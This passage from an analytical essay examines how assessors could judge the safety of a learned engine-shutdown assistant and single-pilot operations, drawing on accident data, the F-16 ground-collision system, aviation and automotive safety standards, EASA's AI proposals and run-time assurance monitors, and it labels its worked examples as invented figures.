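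The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union, calls the plan profit-driven. Its president, Otjan de Bruijn, told TNW that this was the first time EASA had started a regulatory process that wasn't intended to solve a safety problem. He wants clear proof that the technology improves safety, which is a stricter test than equivalent safety. The union has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, as Airbus has in selling aircraft, but his demand seems reasonable if the public is to accept a new kind of risk.

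Part of the disagreement is over whether someone on the ground could do some of the second pilot's work. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report sponsored by the FAA, describes a 2014 experiment that offers limited support for the idea. Two pilots performed about as well in separate rooms, with an audio link, as they did side by side, although they were less sure who was doing what. However, each remote pilot served only one aircraft. This would save no staff, so an airline would probably want each ground operator to cover several flights. A regional storm could then create a queue like the one that delayed Waymo's cars.

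### What accident records leave out

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) reports that analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, but it also cites a finding that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights. *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), from the North American pilots' union ALPA, traces a similar figure to safety audits, in which trained observers watch crews on normal flights. People who want to remove pilots often argue that pilots cause most accidents, but that argument leaves out the malfunctions crews deal with.

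These figures allow a rough comparison. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident at about 1 in 5 million flights. Ten million flights would therefore include about 2 fatal accidents, of which human error might play a part in 1.6, and 2 million flights on which a crew dealt with a malfunction. Most of those malfunctions were probably minor. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 would have killed someone if the crew had done nothing:

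2,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2,000 fatal accidents prevented.

A replacement that made none of the pilots' errors would still have to handle about 99.9% of those 2,000 malfunctions to match the pilots. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented. Nobody seems to have measured the real share, which is a serious gap in the case for removing pilots.

Accident records leave out the flights that crews brought home safely. Pilots rarely report these successes, partly because they regard adapting to problems as an ordinary part of the job. Holbrook and colleagues compare this gap to a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War, where the missing data were from aircraft that had been lost. Planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald advised armouring the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back.

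A major rescue can appear in accident statistics as a failure. In 1989, an engine on United Airlines flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew, helped by an off-duty instructor, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. After DC-10 pilots re-enacted the flight in a simulator, the NTSB concluded that the damaged aircraft could not have landed successfully on a runway. It judged that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

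That last judgment makes flight 232 a poor guide to how an average crew would perform. Sarter and colleagues analysed 14 accidents in which pilots prevented a worse outcome. Their analysis is useful for learning what people can do, but it gives no success rate. Their report also covers TransAsia flight 235, whose crew shut down the working engine in 2015 after the other had lost power. BALPA, the British pilots' union, plans to collect its members' stories of good teamwork, and these will be as selective as accident records.

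Assessors also need to compare the system with what crews actually do rather than with the procedures in the manual. In one study of more than 10 million arrivals at US airports, only 12.4% fully followed the published path and altitudes. Pilots may have had good reasons to deviate, such as avoiding storms. An assessor who assumes that every crew follows the checklist exactly is comparing the engine assistant with stricter compliance than most crews show.

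### Counting the F-16's saves

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is a last safeguard for the pilot, who still flies the aircraft. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. The system follows fixed rules and has no learned component, so its record is weak evidence of how a trained model would behave.

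Its designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to act. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Waiting this long may mean that it fails to prevent some crashes that acting earlier would have prevented. But it only has to do better than the pilot in the last seconds before a crash, when the pilot has not acted.

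An activation counts as a save only if the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Investigators can use the recorded flight path to calculate the last moment at which a pull-up would have worked. They also have to judge whether the pilot would have pulled up by then, which is harder. Here is an invented set of 12 activations:

| State of the pilot | Activations | Chance of a crash without the system | Expected saves |
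|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| Conscious but disoriented | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Already starting to pull up | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Total | 12 | | 7.45 |

The best estimate is about seven saves, though a press release might claim 12. The estimate depends on the percentages in the third column, so investigators should publish their reasons for each one. A count of saves also leaves out any accidents the system causes.

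These judgments are easier for the F-16 system because it acts when the pilot has almost no time left. They are harder for the engine assistant, because if it stops an engine after ten seconds when the pilot had 100 seconds to act, the pilot might well have done the same thing a little later. An airline could fit the assistant with its commands disconnected, record when it would have acted, and see how often pilots dealt with the engine in time. With 30 demands a year across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, this would take years to give a precise answer, but it would show what real crews do without the assistant.

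### How an average hides emergencies

Suppose an airline compares a two-pilot crew with one pilot plus new automation over 1,000 cases, and the new arrangement halves the harm in 99% of them, perhaps because the pilots are better rested.

| | Cases | Harm per case, two pilots | Harm per case, one pilot and automation | Total, two pilots | Total, one pilot and automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
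| Ordinary | 990 | 1 | 0.5 | 990 | 495 |
| Emergency | 10 | 100 | 160 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 1,990 | 2,095 |

The new arrangement is better in 990 of 1,000 cases, but total harm rises by about 5%. It reduces harm by a total of 495 units in the ordinary cases but adds 60 units to each of the ten emergencies. It would be worthwhile only if it added less than 49.5 units per emergency.

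A small trial could easily miss this, because a random sample of 100 cases has about a 37% chance of containing no emergency. Without one, the new arrangement would appear to halve the harm.

Airbus and the pilots could therefore both be right about reduced crews. Extra rest might prevent many small errors on ordinary flights, while having no second pilot might make a few emergencies much worse. To settle this, an assessor needs separate results for each serious kind of emergency, weighted by how often it occurs and how much harm it does. If the reduced crew does worse in one of them, such as a loss of cabin pressure while a pilot is asleep, the airline should have to fix that case or explicitly justify the extra risk.

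## Applying established safety standards and reaching a decision

After comparing the engine assistant with a human crew, the assessor still has to show that the assistant meets safety standards. Engineers developed those standards mainly for valves, wiring and hand-written software, so parts of them don't work for a component that learns from data.

### What established practice takes for granted

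A system safety assessment in aviation lists a system's possible failures and limits how often each may occur, according to its severity class. Engineers calculate how often the hardware will fail. They don't assign software a failure rate, but develop it more rigorously the more harm its errors could do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the strictest level of DO-178C, the aviation software standard. Every requirement must lead to code and tests, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts against the applicant even if it works.

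IEC 61508 divides hardware from software in a similar way. It has four safety integrity levels, and a Level 2 system that acts only on demand must fail on fewer than 1 demand in 100. Engineers can estimate this for hardware from its failure rate and the time between tests. Suppose the motor on the engine assistant's fuel valve seizes once in a million hours, and mechanics test it every 2,000 hours. A seized motor then goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours on average:

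1/1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1 in 1,000 demands.

ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets for hardware, about one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for the most critical car systems. For software, it relies on rigorous development instead of a numerical target.

These methods work if engineers can list the ways a system fails, measure how often its hardware fails, trace its software to written requirements and predict what the operator will do, all of which are harder when the system has a learned component.

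Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, point out that fault trees and failure modes analyses come from work on physical parts that break. These methods already had limits for ordinary software and for people, and Stroeve and colleagues expect machine learning to make those limits matter more. A valve has few ways to fail beyond sticking open, sticking closed, leaking or moving too slowly. But a model that reads infrared pictures of an engine can be wrong even when nothing is broken, perhaps because low sunlight has warmed one side of the casing, and nobody can list every picture that would mislead it.

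The model's errors also don't behave like hardware failures. Testing the valve motor twice as often halves its probability of failure on demand, because mechanics find a seized motor sooner. Running the same pictures through the model more often doesn't lower its probability of failure, because its errors don't come from wear. Every copy in the fleet will also misread the same pictures.

A trained model's requirements are partly in its data. The specification may require the model to detect overheating, but the labels on the training examples determine what it treats as overheating. If someone labelled two burst-duct events "healthy", the model can match its data perfectly and still violate the specification. EASA and the company Daedalean concluded in a study, which Zietsman quotes, that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Zietsman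 also sees a problem in AI systems that give different outputs for the same input. This applies to chatbots that choose words partly at random. A fixed image classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, but engineers still can't trace its parameters to a requirement.

There is little experience with the operator's role. Stroeve and colleagues report that no AI system with a medium level of automation is yet in use in aviation operations. Retraining a model can also change which cases it gets wrong, so a pilot who has learned when to distrust it may have to learn again.

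### Why 99.9% accuracy is not a failure rate of 1 in 1,000

Suppose the developers put an infrared camera on each engine and train a model that classifies 99.9% of test pictures correctly. Overheating is so rare that a model that labeled every picture "healthy" could score just as well. The developers therefore can't use the error rate of 1 in 1,000 in the fault tree as the chance that the assistant misses an overheating engine.

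The figure is no better for needless shutdowns, because it counts errors per picture while the severity limits count failures per flight hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, of which the model would misread 36. Suppose all 36 are false alarms, and the assistant begins a shutdown only after five alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, that happens about

36,000 × 0.001⁵ = 0.000000000036 times an hour, or once in 28 billion hours.

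Errors in successive pictures are rarely independent, though. Sunlight that confuses the model in one picture will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. If each error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, errors come in runs that average ten pictures. There are then 3.6 runs an hour, and 66% of them last for at least five pictures:

3.6 × 0.9⁴ = 2.4 needless shutdowns an hour.

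The same accuracy score is therefore compatible with a superb system and a useless one.

Accuracy on clear images is little help in assessing a branch of the fault tree in which a burst duct has filled the camera's view with smoke.

To justify an entry of 1 in 1,000 for missed interventions, the developers would have to define failure over a whole emergency instead of a single picture. They would then need about 3,000 independent sequences without a failure. Those sequences would have to match the emergencies expected in service, including smoke and damaged sensors.

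### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. It doesn't cover a camera system that brakes for a shadow because its designers didn't account for such shadows. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 in 2022 to fill this gap. The standard addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", which means avoiding unreasonable risk from incomplete specifications, performance limits and foreseeable misuse.

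An assessor using the standard first describes what the function should do and its known limits, then looks for triggering conditions, circumstances that turn a limit into dangerous behaviour. For the engine assistant, these might include low sunlight on the casing or a pilot reducing thrust on the hot engine. The developers can improve the sensors, change the logic or forbid use in those conditions. They test the known triggering conditions, search for unknown ones and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They keep searching for new triggering conditions after release.

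The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups, but they can't directly measure the group nobody knows about. They can estimate how often new kinds of error will still turn up. Suppose testers have recorded 400 wrong outputs and sorted them by cause, and 12 of the causes have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, puts the chance that the next wrong output has a new cause at about

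12 ÷ 400 = 3%.

This assumes that future conditions resemble those in the tests. It doesn't show how harmful the new kind would be, but it gives the assessor a reason to reject a claim that the search is complete.

The approach is just as useful for written rules. The A220's engines shut down on landing even though every part worked as specified. ISO 21448 formally applies only to road vehicles, but an aircraft assessor can use the same search for triggering conditions. The standard sets no universal figure for acceptable risk, so the developers have to propose and defend one.

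### What European regulators have proposed

European rules for learned components in aircraft are still mostly proposals. EASA describes NPA 2025-07, its notice of proposed amendment from November 2025, as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its replies as of September. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists an industry standard that was still a draft in early October, with publication due on 31 December.

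| Text | Status | Relevance to a learned engine assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System safety rules for transport aeroplanes | In force | They apply whatever the technology |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in | Its requirements reach aircraft through aviation rules |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Published guidance, not binding | Covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
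| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposal | Covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Adds Level 3 and more AI techniques |
| Industry standard ED-324 | Draft | Would guide the development of learned components |

An engine assistant that uses a learned component and is meant to work while the pilot is unconscious would be at Level 3, for which Europe has only draft guidance.

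In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will initially limit how critical AI systems can be and will not let them learn while in service. Under its proposals, developers could retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, tells Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. If that is right, a learned component with authority over a fuel valve is at least nine years from approval.

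The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, so it wants developers to declare the conditions in which the system will work and show that it stays within them. This declaration substitutes for the link between requirements and code, which a learned system lacks.

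Showing that the data cover those conditions is difficult. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA's guidance suggests dividing the conditions into small cells and checking the data in each. Suppose the engine assistant uses eight measurements and the developers divide each into ten bands, which makes 100 million cells. A record of five million flight hours, with one entry per hour, would leave at least 95% of them empty. Many of the empty cells represent combinations of readings that cannot occur in flight, but a burst duct might produce readings that fall in one of the others.

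For Level 3, the blog post describes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors it in place of a person. Remote oversight would depend on a connection and on enough free staff, as Waymo's did in San Francisco. Delegated oversight avoids both dependencies, but the monitoring system needs its own safety assessment, and it adds little if it shares sensors or training data with the system it monitors.

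The post also describes a "net safety benefit", which could lower the required assurance level by one step if a system makes operations safer overall. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures. That exclusion matters for the engine assistant because its developers could easily point to the fires it prevents and play down the chance that it shuts down the only working engine.

EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. These are sensible questions, but EASA does not say how much evidence would be enough.

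### Run-time assurance

If engineers can't fully verify a learned component, they can limit what it is able to do. In run-time assurance, a simpler component that they can verify checks each command before it reaches the controls. This monitor can block the command or switch to a fallback. For the engine assistant, it might work like this:

1. The learned component sees signs of overheating and requests a shutdown.
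2. The monitor checks that both temperature sensors are above a warning level, that the other engine is delivering thrust and that the assistant has not already stopped an engine on this flight.
3. If all three conditions hold, the monitor starts the countdown. Otherwise, it blocks the request and warns the pilot.
4. If both sensors stay above the higher shutdown limit for five seconds and the other two conditions hold, the monitor starts the countdown without a request.

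Step 4 is needed because the monitor could otherwise prevent needless shutdowns but not missed ones. With this step, the aeroplane is no worse off when the learned component is silent than it would be with a purely rule-based assistant.

The learned component can affect the outcome only between the warning level and the shutdown limit. If the developers set the warning level low, the component can act earlier, but it can also stop more healthy engines. The component has no effect if they set the warning level equal to the shutdown limit.

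The monitor's benefit also depends on independence. Suppose the learned component requests a needless shutdown once in 1,000 flight hours, and a healthy engine spends a thousandth of its time above the warning level. If the two are unrelated, a needless request gets past the monitor once in a million hours. But hard climbs heat the engines and may also confuse the model. If half of the needless requests come during hard climbs, when a healthy engine is above the warning level a tenth of the time, the rate from those climbs alone is

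1/1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 in 20,000 hours.

That is 50 times worse, although the monitor works exactly as designed.

The strongest guarantees come from problems where engineers already know every correct answer. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained neural networks to reproduce the advice of simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems. For the version that tells aircraft to turn, the networks gave the correct advice in 99.65% of the roughly 2.15 million situations checked. The researchers stored the correct advice for the remaining situations in a table, which the combined system uses in place of the network's answer.

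This makes the combined system correct in every situation on the list, however poor the network is. But the list is a grid with 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, and the guarantee does not cover situations between grid points. The grid also fixes both aircraft at one speed. Christensen and colleagues cite an earlier design that checked whole regions instead of separate points, which gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computation.

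The method is hard to apply to the engine assistant because nobody has a table of correct decisions for damaged engines. A developer who had one might not need a learned component. In the turning example, a plain table of the correct advice would take about 2 megabytes, at one byte per situation, while the combined system takes almost 5. The full collision-avoidance systems cover far more situations, so compression may be more useful there.

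### When no fallback is safe

The F-16's ground-collision system follows the same pattern, with the pilot in place of the learned component and a pull-up as the fallback. Engineers can calculate the last moment when it is still safe to switch to the pull-up.

There may be no such moment when an engine overheats. Suppose the right engine has already stopped and the left one overheats 800 feet above the ground. Cutting its fuel would remove the last source of thrust, but leaving it running may cause a fire. Because the monitor has a rule against stopping a second engine, the assistant will leave it running. Engineers can verify that the monitor follows this rule, but they can't verify that the people on board will survive.

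Handing the choice to the pilot doesn't make it safe either, especially if the pilot is overloaded. A second learned component might choose better, but it would need its own monitor, which would have the same problem.

Developers can still make this happen less often. They can have the assistant act earlier, while both choices remain open, or forbid flights that begin with a doubtful engine. For the remaining cases, they should choose the least harmful action in advance, using the same estimates of harm that set the threshold for acting. With the earlier figures, the assistant would have to be 98% sure before stopping the last engine. The safety argument should describe such cases as a choice between harms, because calling the rule a "safe state" would hide the remaining risk.

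### Should AI borrow aviation's methods?

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that aviation proves verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds are possible for highly complex systems, and that AI regulation lacks them. A severity limit does give developers a target they can miss, unlike a general promise of "trustworthy AI". But the paper's main example is DO-178, the family of software standards that includes DO-178C, which doesn't measure how often software fails. Aviation regulators set numerical limits for failures of the whole system, but they trust the software because of how engineers developed it, and that basis for trust is the hardest part to transfer to a learned component.

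*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, and calls certification based on requirements unsuitable for systems developed from data. Stroeve and colleagues object for a different reason, arguing that an AI component's safety depends on the people, procedures and other systems around it. They propose a seven-step cycle that examines ten areas, from safety and security to legal liability, at each stage of design. This would catch problems that a fault tree leaves out, but they have illustrated it mainly on one research system for air traffic controllers, and it doesn't cover generative AI or systems that adapt in use.

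The European Cockpit Association, the pilots' union that opposes reduced crews, tells Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and that "black box" systems are unsuitable. In practice, this would exclude most neural networks from safety-critical jobs. The union may welcome that result, but its position is also a fair reading of what aviation has required so far.

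Zietsman accepts that aviation's methods don't work for the AI system itself, but thinks they can apply to the documents that govern it, such as its instructions and operating policy. Each document would state how people can check its claims and which changes end its validity. His paper promotes his own framework for writing such documents and doesn't show that better documents lead to fewer accidents. The expiry condition is still a good idea, and an approval can include one without the rest of the framework.

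Methods that don't depend on how engineers built the component seem the most useful to borrow. A severity limit still makes sense for a learned engine assistant, as does the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. So does the British nuclear practice of refusing to assume that software fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, however good its record. Traceability from requirements to code works for the monitor but not for the learned component, which needs evidence from data and tests.

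### The safety argument

A safety argument, often called a safety case, consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an explanation of why the evidence is enough. It should also include the assumptions, so that a reviewer can challenge them. The table shows part of a safety case for the rule-based engine assistant, without the learned component, using the invented figures from earlier sections.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption | If the assumption is wrong |
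|---|---|---|---|
| It very rarely stops the wrong engine | Fault tree gives 1.1 per billion flight hours | Mechanics have swapped the sensor connections on only 1 aeroplane in 10,000 | At 1 in 1,000, the rate is about 10 per billion |
| Completed needless shutdowns are rare | A fault starts one in 100,000 hours, and pilots stop 99% | Pilots stop 99% | At 90%, the rate is ten times the hazardous limit |
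| It misses few demands | It misses about 1 in 900 | Only 10% of overheating engines fail quickly | At 30%, it misses about 1 in 330 |
| It makes a lone pilot safer | 30 accidents per 10,000 overheating engines instead of 60 | The pilot is average | A careful pilot alone has 25 |

An assumption is most worrying when it has weak support and would change the decision if it were wrong. Here, the most worrying assumption is the pilots' 99% success rate, which no trial of ordinary size could support. A test before each flight can largely deal with the swapped connections.

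Developers usually write the safety argument themselves, and they have an incentive to find it convincing. The assessor should ask someone who didn't work on the design to write the strongest case for refusing approval, and require the developers to answer each point.

### Four requests and four decisions

Suppose an airline asks to use the engine assistant in four ways. The assessor could reasonably reach a different decision on each.

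The airline first asks to use the learned component only to show the pilot that an engine's temperature looks unusual. If a false warning adds only slightly to the pilot's work, it counts as a minor failure, and the limit is about one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. The component gives false warnings at about that rate, so the assessor could approve this use. The display should not recommend a shutdown, because a wrong recommendation could do much more harm.

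Next, the airline wants the rule-based assistant to stop engines on flights that already have one pilot. Just after take-off, a needless shutdown might be hazardous, and the design meets the limit for hazardous failures only with the unsupported 99% figure. In cruise, the same shutdown might be major. The limit is then about 1 in 100,000 hours, and the fault rate meets it without operator credit. The assessor could therefore approve the assistant for cruise only, with a test for swapped sensors before each flight. If a fifth of the assistant's benefit comes outside cruise, this restriction means that accidents per 10,000 overheating engines fall from 60 to 36 instead of 30.

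The third request is to let the learned component start a shutdown early in cruise, subject to the monitor. The assessor could ask for more evidence here, which the airline would collect by recording the component's requests with its commands disconnected. A fleet flying three million hours a year needs about five weeks to collect 300,000 hours. If the monitor would have passed no needless commands in that time, the rate of such commands is below 1 in 100,000 flight hours, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, as in the hard-climb example, the record would show about 15 of them. For use just after take-off, the hazardous limit would require 30 million hours, or ten years. Five weeks would also include only about three real demands, so evidence on early detection would take much longer to collect. In Europe, the developers would also have to show that the monitor keeps the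 component's errors out of the most critical classes.

Finally, the airline asks to use one pilot on flights that now have two. The assessor should refuse, because a lone pilot with the assistant has twice as many accidents as the present two-pilot crew. More testing of the same design wouldn't change that comparison. The airline could apply again with a design that is at least as safe as the two-pilot crew, both on average and in each serious kind of emergency.

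Each approval should state the conditions that would end it. Zietsman describes a useful model in DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools. When a tool's environment changes, its approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the change makes no difference. For the engine assistant, such changes would include a new software version, a retrained model, different sensors, or routes where fast engine failures are more common. The airline would have to justify continued use, so the assessor wouldn't need to prove that the assistant had become dangerous.

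The approval should also include conditions for suspending it in service. If the assistant really begins one needless shutdown per 100,000 flight hours, the chance of two or more in the first 20,000 hours is less than 2%. One condition could therefore be that a second needless shutdown in that period removes the assistant's authority to stop engines until investigators find the cause.
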